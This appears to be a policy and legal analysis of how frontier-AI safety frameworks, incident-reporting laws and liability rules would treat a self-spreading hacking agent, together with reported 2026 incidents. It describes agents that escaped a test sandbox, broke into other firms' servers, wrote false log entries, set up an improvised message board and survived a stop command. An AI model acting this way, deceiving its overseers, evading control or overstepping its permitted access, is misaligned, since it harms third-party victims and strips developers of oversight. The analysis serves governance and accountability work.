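*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw a model that criminals are clearly abusing, and people will probably notice abuse while it is still small-scale. This approach works much less well once the agent has installed an open-weight model elsewhere, as happened in Palisade's tests.

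Companies could count self-spreading as an aggravating factor within the cyber category, which might work better than a separate replication threshold. A model with moderate hacking ability would then need High safeguards if it could also install lasting copies of itself. OpenAI's worm scenario for Astra partly reflects this approach, but it applies only to a model that has already reached Critical.

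### The result, and where thresholds stop

The table summarises the verdicts, on the assumption that the seven firms had ordinary defences and that the agent hid nothing from the group.

| Framework | Provision | Does the running example meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High cyber | Probably |
| | Critical cyber | No sign of it |
| | Long-range autonomy | Probably |
| | Autonomous replication | No, because the agent spreads by hacking |
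| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks | Tier 2 |
| | Loss of control | Fits the definition, but only tier 1 |
| Anthropic, version 1 | Replication threshold | Very likely |
| Anthropic, version 2 | Autonomy checkpoint | Likely, but it leads only to more testing and preparation |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Replication | No threshold to meet |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyber uplift | Can't tell from an incident this small |
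| | Instrumental reasoning | No sign of it |

These verdicts are about the model, so they don't depend on who operates it. Every cyber rating in the table would be the same if the authorised tester had launched the agent, or if the stop command had reached all 40 copies. Companies set thresholds to decide how to protect a model before anything has happened, so a threshold can't be used to tell whether an event was misuse, an accident or a loss of control. An incident can still lead a company to reassess a model or its safeguards, as OpenAI did after July. OpenAI handles incidents under a separate response plan.

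The other limit, which is more serious for the six firms, is that a company's framework binds only that company, and the extortion group has promised nothing to anyone. If the developer of the group's model had a framework, the developer could have used it to decide whether to publish the weights, but the framework can do little more after publication. OpenAI, for instance, treats the release of weights as a change that may need a new assessment, and its testers should take into account that users can retrain such a model.

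OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements in an area if a competitor releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that strict limits on one model achieve less when criminals can use another of equal ability. An open-weight model that is good enough for the extortion group could therefore lead to looser safeguards on hosted models too.

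## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply to the few companies that publish safety frameworks. In the running example, they require nothing of the extortion group, and the seven victims' duties come from older laws on hacking and data breaches. Only the model's developer might have to report the event to an AI authority. Whether it must can depend on whether the event counts as a cyberattack or a loss of control, because California's threshold of harm for reporting is much higher for a cyberattack.

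### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers *frontier developers*, who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the central term is "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

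- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The group named a target and then left its agent alone for three days. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but nobody approved the individual break-ins, so this was probably the kind of cyberattack the Act describes. That argument weakens the more closely a criminal supervises an agent. The Rhysida attacker, who approved sensitive actions, might fall outside the definition. So might a hacker who used a model only as an adviser and did $2 billion of damage. The definition therefore leaves out much of the help that models give human hackers, which is odd because the legislature's findings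 at the start of the Act list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of "malicious uses and malfunctions".

The term "evading" control is harder to apply. The Act covers evasion of the user's control as well as the developer's, which matters here because the developer of an open-weight model has little control left to evade. The group is the user and can't stop ten copies, but those copies have done nothing to avoid the stop command. An agent that knowingly ignored an order to stay inside the target company would fit the term better.

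In either case the harm is far below $1 billion, which the seven firms would reach only if they lost an average of about $143 million each. Intangible property counts, so stolen or locked files might add to the total, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. It is less clear whether lost sales, which made up much of the cost of NotPetya, count.

Developers have to report "critical safety incidents", and the Act lists four.

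| Incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Presumably more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

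The choice of label could therefore decide whether the developer has to report. Suppose one of the six outside firms is a clinic, and a patient dies because the agent has locked the clinic's files. One death meets the harm threshold for a loss of control but falls far short of the one for a catastrophic cyberattack. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a developer and the state could disagree about whether this death qualifies. The case for reporting would be strong if one of the ten stray copies locked the files after the stop command had failed. It would be weaker if the group could still have stopped the copy that locked them. In the original example nobody is hurt, so the developer wouldn't have to report under either label.

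A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, though only the state attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face this penalty.

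### How OpenAI restates the law

The figure of 50 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only deaths, while the Act's also counts serious injuries. A cyberattack that seriously injured 60 hospital patients and killed none would meet the Act's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI introduces its figure with the word "including", so it may not intend it as a strict limit.

The Act groups cyberattacks with the autonomous crimes that OpenAI lists under loss of control. OpenAI puts hacking in a separate category, cyber offence, which it describes as the risk of *enabling* large, sophisticated attacks. The Act's wording plainly covers an agent that hacks strangers without supervision, but this case doesn't fit neatly into either of OpenAI's categories. If a person closely supervises the agent's attack, OpenAI's cyber category covers it, but the Act's definition probably doesn't.

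These differences don't change what the law requires OpenAI to report, and the company says it checks each incident against the applicable laws. But the differences could affect which events its staff recognise as serious enough to check.

### SB 53 and the July break-in

The Hugging Face break-in was an early public test of SB 53. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local. The law did not cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. There were no known injuries, and nothing suggested damage close to $1 billion.

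California's AI law excludes deception of the developer from reporting only when it occurs in a test designed to elicit it, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it gives, as a further reason the incident wasn't reportable, that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The agents' false log entries and improvised message board were arguably reportable deception, but the deception would also have had to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

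Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that the break-in would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener is probably right, because SB 1047 did not require an injury. Its definition of an incident included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, the spread to the six firms might have triggered a report if the agent had disobeyed a clear order, but might not have if it had followed a vague one.

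On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the July break-in well. The proposal would do little about the extortion group's agent, whose model was already outside its developer's control when the attack began.

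The legislature's session ended ten days later. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. In November, Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still said that California needed to ensure, among other things, that sufficient information about serious incidents is reported. SB 53 requires an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of its definition of an incident.

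### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

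The Code requires developers to assess cyber offence and loss of control as separate systemic risks. Cyber offence is the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for criminals. The Code's reporting deadlines depend on what the model led to, directly or indirectly, and not on which of these risks was involved.

| Outcome | First report due within |
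|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The running example fits the five-day category best. That category doesn't require anyone to be hurt, and the developer has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The meaning of "serious" is debatable, but break-ins at seven companies would probably qualify.

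The Code sets no separate reporting deadline for loss of control. If the ten stray copies did no further damage, they would still fit the Code's description of that risk, but their existence alone would not have to be reported. The nearest reportable outcome is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. That category hardly applies to the group's agent, because the developer had already published the weights.

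A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to rely on the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which has no category for cyberattacks. The locked files might count as serious harm to property, and stolen personal data might count as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, but a developer's lawyers could contest both.

Europe's rules appear to cover the Hugging Face break-in, although California's did not. OpenAI has signed the Code, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other was an internal research model, for which the duty to report is less clear. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules and proposals, concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

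### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has to report under it in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law. The running example would therefore probably go unreported in New York too, unless the loss of control injured somebody.

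New York's RAISE Act differs most from California's law in its reporting deadline, which is 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Polk says a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

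Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law's 72-hour reporting period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A company that received an alert about its agents could not safely wait until its investigation was finished to start counting the hours.

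Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that lets companies give the government access to models before release, but CSIS's description of the scheme mentions no duty to report incidents. The federal proposal most relevant to the running example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of a loss of control. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January.

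Under the bill's broad definition, which Stix and colleagues quote, a system has escaped control if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". On a literal reading, the agent met that definition when it entered the first outside machine, whatever the reason and even if every copy would have stopped on command. A tester's mistyped address might be enough, as under Barrett and colleagues' definition. The bill's list ends with unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity". A court might read that phrase as limiting the earlier items, but the wording doesn't clearly require this.

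### The running example under each law

These verdicts assume that the model is large enough for each law to cover it, its developer knows about the attack, and nobody is hurt.

| Law | Reportable as cyber? | Reportable as loss of control? | If one person is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Yes, if loss of control caused the injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Probably not | Probably not | Probably the same as California |
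| EU, for signatories of the Code | Probably, within 5 days | No separate category | Still reportable as cyber; a serious injury also has a 15-day deadline |
| EU, AI Act alone | Possibly, as harm to property or a breach of rights | No separate category | Yes, if the injury is serious |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No duty to report | Fits the definition, but no duty to report | No change |

An open-weight model that is good enough to spread on weakly defended machines may be too small for either California's SB 53 or the EU's rules to cover. By a common rule of thumb, the computing used in training is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens the model learned from. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that copied itself across Palisade's machines, would need about 617 trillion tokens to reach SB 53's threshold. Alibaba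 reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The EU normally presumes systemic risk at a tenth of SB 53's threshold, which a model of that size would still need about 62 trillion tokens to reach, though the Commission can also designate smaller models.

Publishing a larger model's weights does not exempt its developer from reporting. The AI Act frees some open-source developers from paperwork, but not if their models have systemic risk, and SB 53 has no exception for open weights. However, the developer may never learn of the attack. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the Code's deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A provider with logs could find out fairly quickly, but the developer of the group's downloaded model would probably have to hear about it from the police or the news.

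### Police, cyber agencies and AI offices

If the authorities treat the case as misuse, the police lead the response. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries whatever software the intruder used, and detectives can follow payments, seize rented servers and make arrests. They can sometimes clean victims' machines too. In 2021 the FBI got a court's permission to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned servers in the United States, which could be a precedent for removing copies of an escaped agent that the servers' owners haven't noticed.

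National cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, help victims and warn other organisations, and they learn about many attacks from the victims. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, companies in important sectors must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. These duties depend on the damage or the data involved, so the six outside firms could comply fully without knowing that the intruder was an AI agent.

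Loss of control is more naturally a matter for AI authorities, but they have less power over an attack in progress. The EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer but can't make arrests. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly test models and advise governments, and neither is set up to take over a criminal investigation. The British institute was also the operator in one of the summer's incidents, so it would have been an awkward choice to investigate that case independently.

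California has brought some of this work together. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the portal for SB 53 reports, and the Office of the Governor of California (2026) describes the same centre as the state's hub for coordinating cyber incidents. Members of the public can use the portal, so one of the six firms could itself report the agent. State officials must review developers' reports, but the Act only says they "may" review the public's. They can choose whether to pass a developer's report to other agencies or the federal government.

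Possibly none of these bodies would deal with the authorised tester's accident. The police might see no criminal intent, and a cyber agency might stop working on the case once the firms had blocked the agent's way in. The tester has no duty to report to the AI Office, because Article 55 applies to the model's developer. Somebody would still have to find the ten copies, and unless the tester's contract assigns that job, it would probably be left to the tester and the owners of the machines.

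The developer doesn't know about the extortion group's break-ins, and the victims may not know which model was involved. An investigator who finds the model's files on an infected server could link the model to the break-ins, but neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires the investigator to tell the developer. The Code encourages signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, which helps only if those reports identify the model.

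## Who is legally responsible

The six outside firms will want compensation for the cost of cleaning up after the attack, and prosecutors will want to charge someone. The possible defendants are the operator, the model's developer, and the companies that rented out the servers or made the agent software. American law matters most because the main lawsuits over the 2026 incidents are in California. Under that law, a hacking conviction generally requires intent, but a court can order compensation for carelessness, and occasionally without any fault.

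### What Robert Morris had to intend

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal hacking law in the United States. When prosecutors charged Morris over his 1988 worm, the provision they used covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, which would have required prosecutors to prove that he meant to stop people using their machines.

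The Second Circuit rejected this argument in 1991, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 version put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version mentioned intent only once, before the access. Congress had also wanted to protect people who open somebody else's files by mistake, which is a concern about access rather than damage. Another appeals court rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Sablan* (1996), as Kerr (2003) notes in *Cybercrime's Scope*.

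Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his permission, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. But he had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The extortion group therefore can't defend itself by saying that its agent did more damage than it expected. The ruling is less useful for the 25 outside machines, because Morris wanted his worm to spread widely and the judges did not have to consider a program that entered a computer its operator had put off limits.

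### Three grades of damage

Congress has since divided the offence into three grades, which appear in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure, § 1030*.

| Grade | What prosecutors must prove | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional damage | The defendant knowingly sent a program or command and intentionally caused damage without authorisation | 10 years |
| Reckless damage | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and recklessly caused damage | 5 years |
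| Damage without either | The defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused damage and loss | 1 year |

The two longer terms apply only if the attack had one of several listed consequences, such as $5,000 in losses or damage to ten computers within a year. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Locking files clearly counts, and installing an unwanted model that ties up the machine probably does. If the agent only copied files, prosecutors could charge a separate offence, obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

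The middle grade covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, requires proof that the defendant "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization". Someone who recklessly lets an agent enter a stranger's network has not committed this offence, however severe the damage.

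### The 15 machines and the 25

The table shows how these grades apply to the extortion group and the authorised tester. No court has yet ruled on a case like this, so the table's conclusions about the outside machines are predictions.

| Machines | Extortion group | Authorised tester |
|---|---|---|
| 15 at the target | Intentional damage | No offence, because the client gave permission |
| 25 outside, vague instructions | Probably reckless damage, perhaps intentional | Probably no offence |
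| 25 outside, wrong setting | Probably intentional damage | No offence |
| 25 outside, agent disobeyed | Doubtful | No offence |

The group's members could get ten years in prison for the 15 machines alone, and demanding a ransom is a separate offence with a maximum of five years. The outside machines could still greatly increase the sentence. If one of the six firms is a clinic and a patient dies because the agent locked the clinic's files, the maximum rises to life, provided that the group recklessly caused the death through an offence of intentional damage.

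A wrong setting helps the tester's legal defence but not the group's. The tester believed the client owned every address on the list, so any unauthorised access was a mistake. The group knew it had no permission to enter any of those addresses, whoever owned them, and it meant to damage the machines there. Its error about the owner is like a burglar's error about which family lives in a house. A wrong setting seemed one of the weaker moral grounds for calling the spread misuse, but it may be the easiest of the three explanations for a prosecutor to use against the group.

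If the instructions were vague, prosecutors would compare the group to Morris and argue that it wanted the agent on every machine within reach. If the agent disobeyed an instruction to stay out of other firms' computers, intent would be harder to prove. Prosecutors could argue that the intent to damage the target's computers transfers to the others, as it does when someone shoots at one person and hits another, but courts might not extend that rule to hacking. They could also use the group's later conduct as evidence. If the agent's reports listed the outside firms on the first day and the group let it run until the third, the later access starts to look intentional.

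The same reasoning could apply to a tester who saw the reports and did nothing. It could also apply to one who strongly suspected that the list included strangers' addresses and deliberately avoided checking, because American courts often treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. A tester who was merely careless does not fit any of the three grades.

### The Justice Department's problem with intent

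AI companies that test their own models are in much the same position as the tester. KQED observed that OpenAI had told its models to hack but had not told them to break into another company's servers. In a September Associated Press report, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) found that former prosecutors disagreed about whether anyone could be charged in that situation.

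Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, pointed out that the law repeatedly refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to a company that never asked it to enter another network. Michael Zweiback, who used to head a cybercrime section of federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department could use existing laws against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

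Zweiback may have other offences in mind, but recklessness alone would not satisfy the reckless-damage grade, because prosecutors would first have to prove that the company intended the access. The best evidence against OpenAI is that its staff resumed testing after learning in early July 2026 that agents had gained administrator rights on its software store. That suggests recklessness about an escape, but it falls well short of showing that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

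Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed, according to the AFP report *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (eNCA, 2026). He said a defendant would have to be at least reckless, which he described as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. Lawyers normally use "reckless" to mean ignoring a serious risk, which is easier to prove.

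The government has shown little interest in testing the point in court. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, not those who build something lawful that a criminal then alters and spreads. The developer of the extortion group's model would be safe under that policy, and probably under the law too. Publishing weights is not itself unauthorised access, and prosecutors who charged the developer with helping the group would normally have to prove that the developer meant to assist the crime.

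### Suing the operator

The six firms can sue even if nobody has been convicted. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims claim compensation from whoever broke it, typically if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of responding to the attack counts towards that sum. The firms would have a strong case against the group, but they would have to find its members and money that a court could seize.

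A tester who has not broken the Act is easier to find and may well have insurance. The firms would probably sue the tester for *negligence*. They would have to show that the tester owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the standard of a reasonable professional, and so caused them a kind of harm that the law compensates.

Carelessness may be the easiest part to prove. A tester who launches a self-replicating agent should probably enforce the scope with software that the agent can't change. If the tester relied only on the model following its instructions, the firms have a good argument that the tester was careless under all three explanations for the spread. If the tester had such software but somebody entered the wrong addresses, the dispute is about how carefully a professional would have checked the list.

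A bigger obstacle is that most American states restrict negligence claims for financial losses, such as lost sales, when there is no injury or property damage. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. So a firm that spent $200,000 wiping its computers could prove that the tester was careless and still recover little. A court might also reduce the damages because the firm had left an old flaw unrepaired.

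*Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities* would remove the need to prove carelessness. Courts have applied it to blasting and storing explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care. An agent that carries its own model from one stranger's machine to the next is still unusual, though ordinary penetration testing with agents may soon be too common to qualify. The physical harm requirement would exclude many attacks on office computers, but an agent that could reach a hospital or a chemical plant might meet it.

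### The developer, and the criminal in between

A developer's lawyers will usually begin by blaming the criminal who used the model, a defence that works only some of the time in negligence law. If a landlord leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked and a burglar attacks a tenant, the landlord may still be liable, because a lock is meant to prevent such crimes. Similarly, the six firms could argue that publishing a capable hacking model was careless because criminals would use it.

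Anyone suing the developer would face two further difficulties. American courts are reluctant to make people protect strangers from criminals without a special relationship, such as the one between landlord and tenant. The developer could also argue that the group would otherwise have downloaded a rival's equally capable model. If that is true, publishing this one may not have caused the attack.

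Courts have sometimes imposed strict liability even when the damage was caused by someone else's deliberate crime. In 1978 Alaska's supreme court held companies liable for the damage after thieves blew up a store of explosives near Anchorage to hide a theft. Other courts may be less willing to do so, particularly in England, where a stranger's malicious act is usually a defence. The firms suing would also have to persuade a judge that publishing a model's weights resembles storing explosives, which is hard to argue when most users do nothing dangerous with them.

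Under American *product liability* law, victims must show that a product was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. Courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot. Such a claim would depend heavily on why the agent spread. A model that enters a supplier's server against a clear order is arguably defective, but if the group gave the model the wrong addresses, it worked properly and the group made the mistake.

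A model that helps criminals at all might also have a design defect, but victims often have to show that a safer design was feasible. This is hard to show for an open-weight model, because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. If the group had removed them, the developer could also argue that the group caused any defect.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume some of these elements when the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

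Under the directive, a manufacturer remains just as liable even when someone else's act helped cause the damage, as when a hacker exploits a security flaw in the product. The product must still be defective, so the rule does not make a developer liable for every crime that someone commits with its model.

The six firms would gain almost nothing from the directive. Only individuals can claim under it, for injury, damaged property or lost data, and it excludes property and data used only for work. A patient harmed because the clinic's files were locked could sue the developer, but the clinic could not claim for its computers. The firms would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed another directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but abandoned it in 2025.

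The developer might also avoid liability under the directive in two other ways. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and courts will have to decide whether that covers a company that gives away model weights to attract paying customers. If the group used a model that was on the market before the start date, the 1985 directive applies instead, and it is much less clear about software.

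### Servers and agent software

The firm that rented servers to the group is an unlikely defendant at first, because renting out computers is an ordinary business and hosting firms generally have no duty to watch everything their customers do. But if a victim reports that an attack is coming from the firm's machines and the firm ignores the report for two days, it could be liable for harm that a prompt shutdown would have prevented. That harm would not include anything the ten stray copies did, because they no longer needed the rented servers.

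The provider of a hosted model would face more legal risk, because it has logs of what the agent was doing and can close the account. If it had acted quickly, its lawyers would also have better evidence in its defense from those logs.

The maker of the agent software may be liable for the stop command, which seems defective because it missed ten copies of the agent, a quarter of the total. The defect can only have caused what those copies did after the group sent the command, by which time the agent had already entered all 25 outside machines. The six firms would therefore have to separate that later damage from the damage of the first three days. The group would have little hope of winning a lawsuit against the maker, since courts rarely help criminals recover losses from their own crimes.

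The tester could claim against the seller for the same failure under the purchase contract, unless the contract excluded such claims. That exclusion would not normally bind the six firms, because they never agreed to it.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face decided at the end of July not to sue for the time being, and two days later its head, Clément Delangue, called for changes to American law to deal with such attacks, eNCA reports. The company has until about July 2028 to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows two years for a civil suit. But the Act bars suits for negligent software design, so Hugging Face would probably have to rely on other laws if its only complaint was that OpenAI had built its models or test environment badly.

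A nonprofit has sued OpenAI without waiting for the victim, Hugging Face, to do so. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a complaint dated 29 September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. LASST wants a court order against further hacking, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

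LASST relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST must still prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI acted knowingly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. A judge might find that OpenAI knew it had a containment problem but did not know that the agents would enter Hugging Face. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over computers it doesn't own.

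California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires proof that OpenAI intended a break-in. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and that it admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

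*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it may not help OpenAI much in court, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to call foreseeable.

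Other states are still investigating. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Baker (2026) reports another from Delaware in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Delaware had approved OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier.

### Whether the law has a gap

Some people think existing law is good enough because software has no legal intent. On this view, courts should ask what the people involved wanted, knew and should have prevented, as they do with any other tool. Bonta's complaint takes this approach when it dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the situation might be comparable to a tiger whose owner left the cage unlocked. Traditional law is stricter than Nelson's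 comparison suggests, since the owner of a tiger is usually liable for the harm it does even if the cage was locked.

Others see a gap in the law when an agent breaks in and no person intended it. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the law would be clear if a person had done it, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent's actions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares the agent to an employee and argues that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its staff had broken into Hugging Face. Employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but the law has no such rule for software.

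In the extortion group's case, the two sides would reach nearly the same result. The group is criminally liable for what happened to the 15 machines, and its malice towards the target also makes it easier for the outside firms to bring a civil claim. But those firms have no defendant they can find, and a new rule about machine intent would not help them find one.

If the tester was careless, the six firms can sue for negligence, whatever the agent "intended". But if the tester gave a clear order, checked the list of addresses and set up a good barrier, and the agent still found a way around it, nobody has committed a crime or been negligent. The firms would then probably bear their own losses, unless the model was defective or a court applied strict liability. Under a rule like the one that makes employers liable for their employees' acts, the tester would have to pay.

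The law does have a gap, but it is narrower than Stan suggests. It is clearest when a careful operator launches an agent that disobeys. A separate gap, for purely financial losses, affects victims of careless operators too and has nothing to do with AI. Whether criminal law also has a gap depends on whether careless hacking should be a crime. When Congress rewrote the federal hacking law in 1986, it deliberately left out access that was mistaken, inadvertent or careless.

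The choice between "misuse" and "accident" matters most in a criminal court, because it depends largely on what the operator intended. It could determine whether the tester is guilty of a crime, but calling the escape an accident would not clear the group. "Accident" is a much weaker defence in a civil court, since negligence law exists largely to compensate people for accidents. The developer's liability may depend more on whether the model was misaligned, because a model's failure to follow a clear order is the best evidence of a defect.

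None of these laws makes "loss of control" a separate ground of liability. A failed stop command can still create new duties, because a person who has set a danger in motion must usually take reasonable steps to prevent further harm. The tester would therefore have to warn the six firms promptly about the ten copies. If the tester says nothing and a copy locks a firm's files a week later, that firm can sue over the failure to warn, even if the original escape was nobody's fault.

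## When the operator is a state

National courts usually refuse to hear claims against foreign governments, so the six outside firms could do little in court if the operator were a state. Their governments could still rely on international law, which is stricter than national law about an agent that exceeds its scope but much harder to enforce.

Suppose an intelligence agency launched the agent to copy one foreign company's secrets, and some of the six outside firms are in a third country. The rest of the running example stays the same.

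### Whether the state answers for the agent

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Its articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as existing law. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 4 attributes the conduct of a state's organs, such as its armed forces and intelligence agencies, to the state. Under Article 7, this remains true even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

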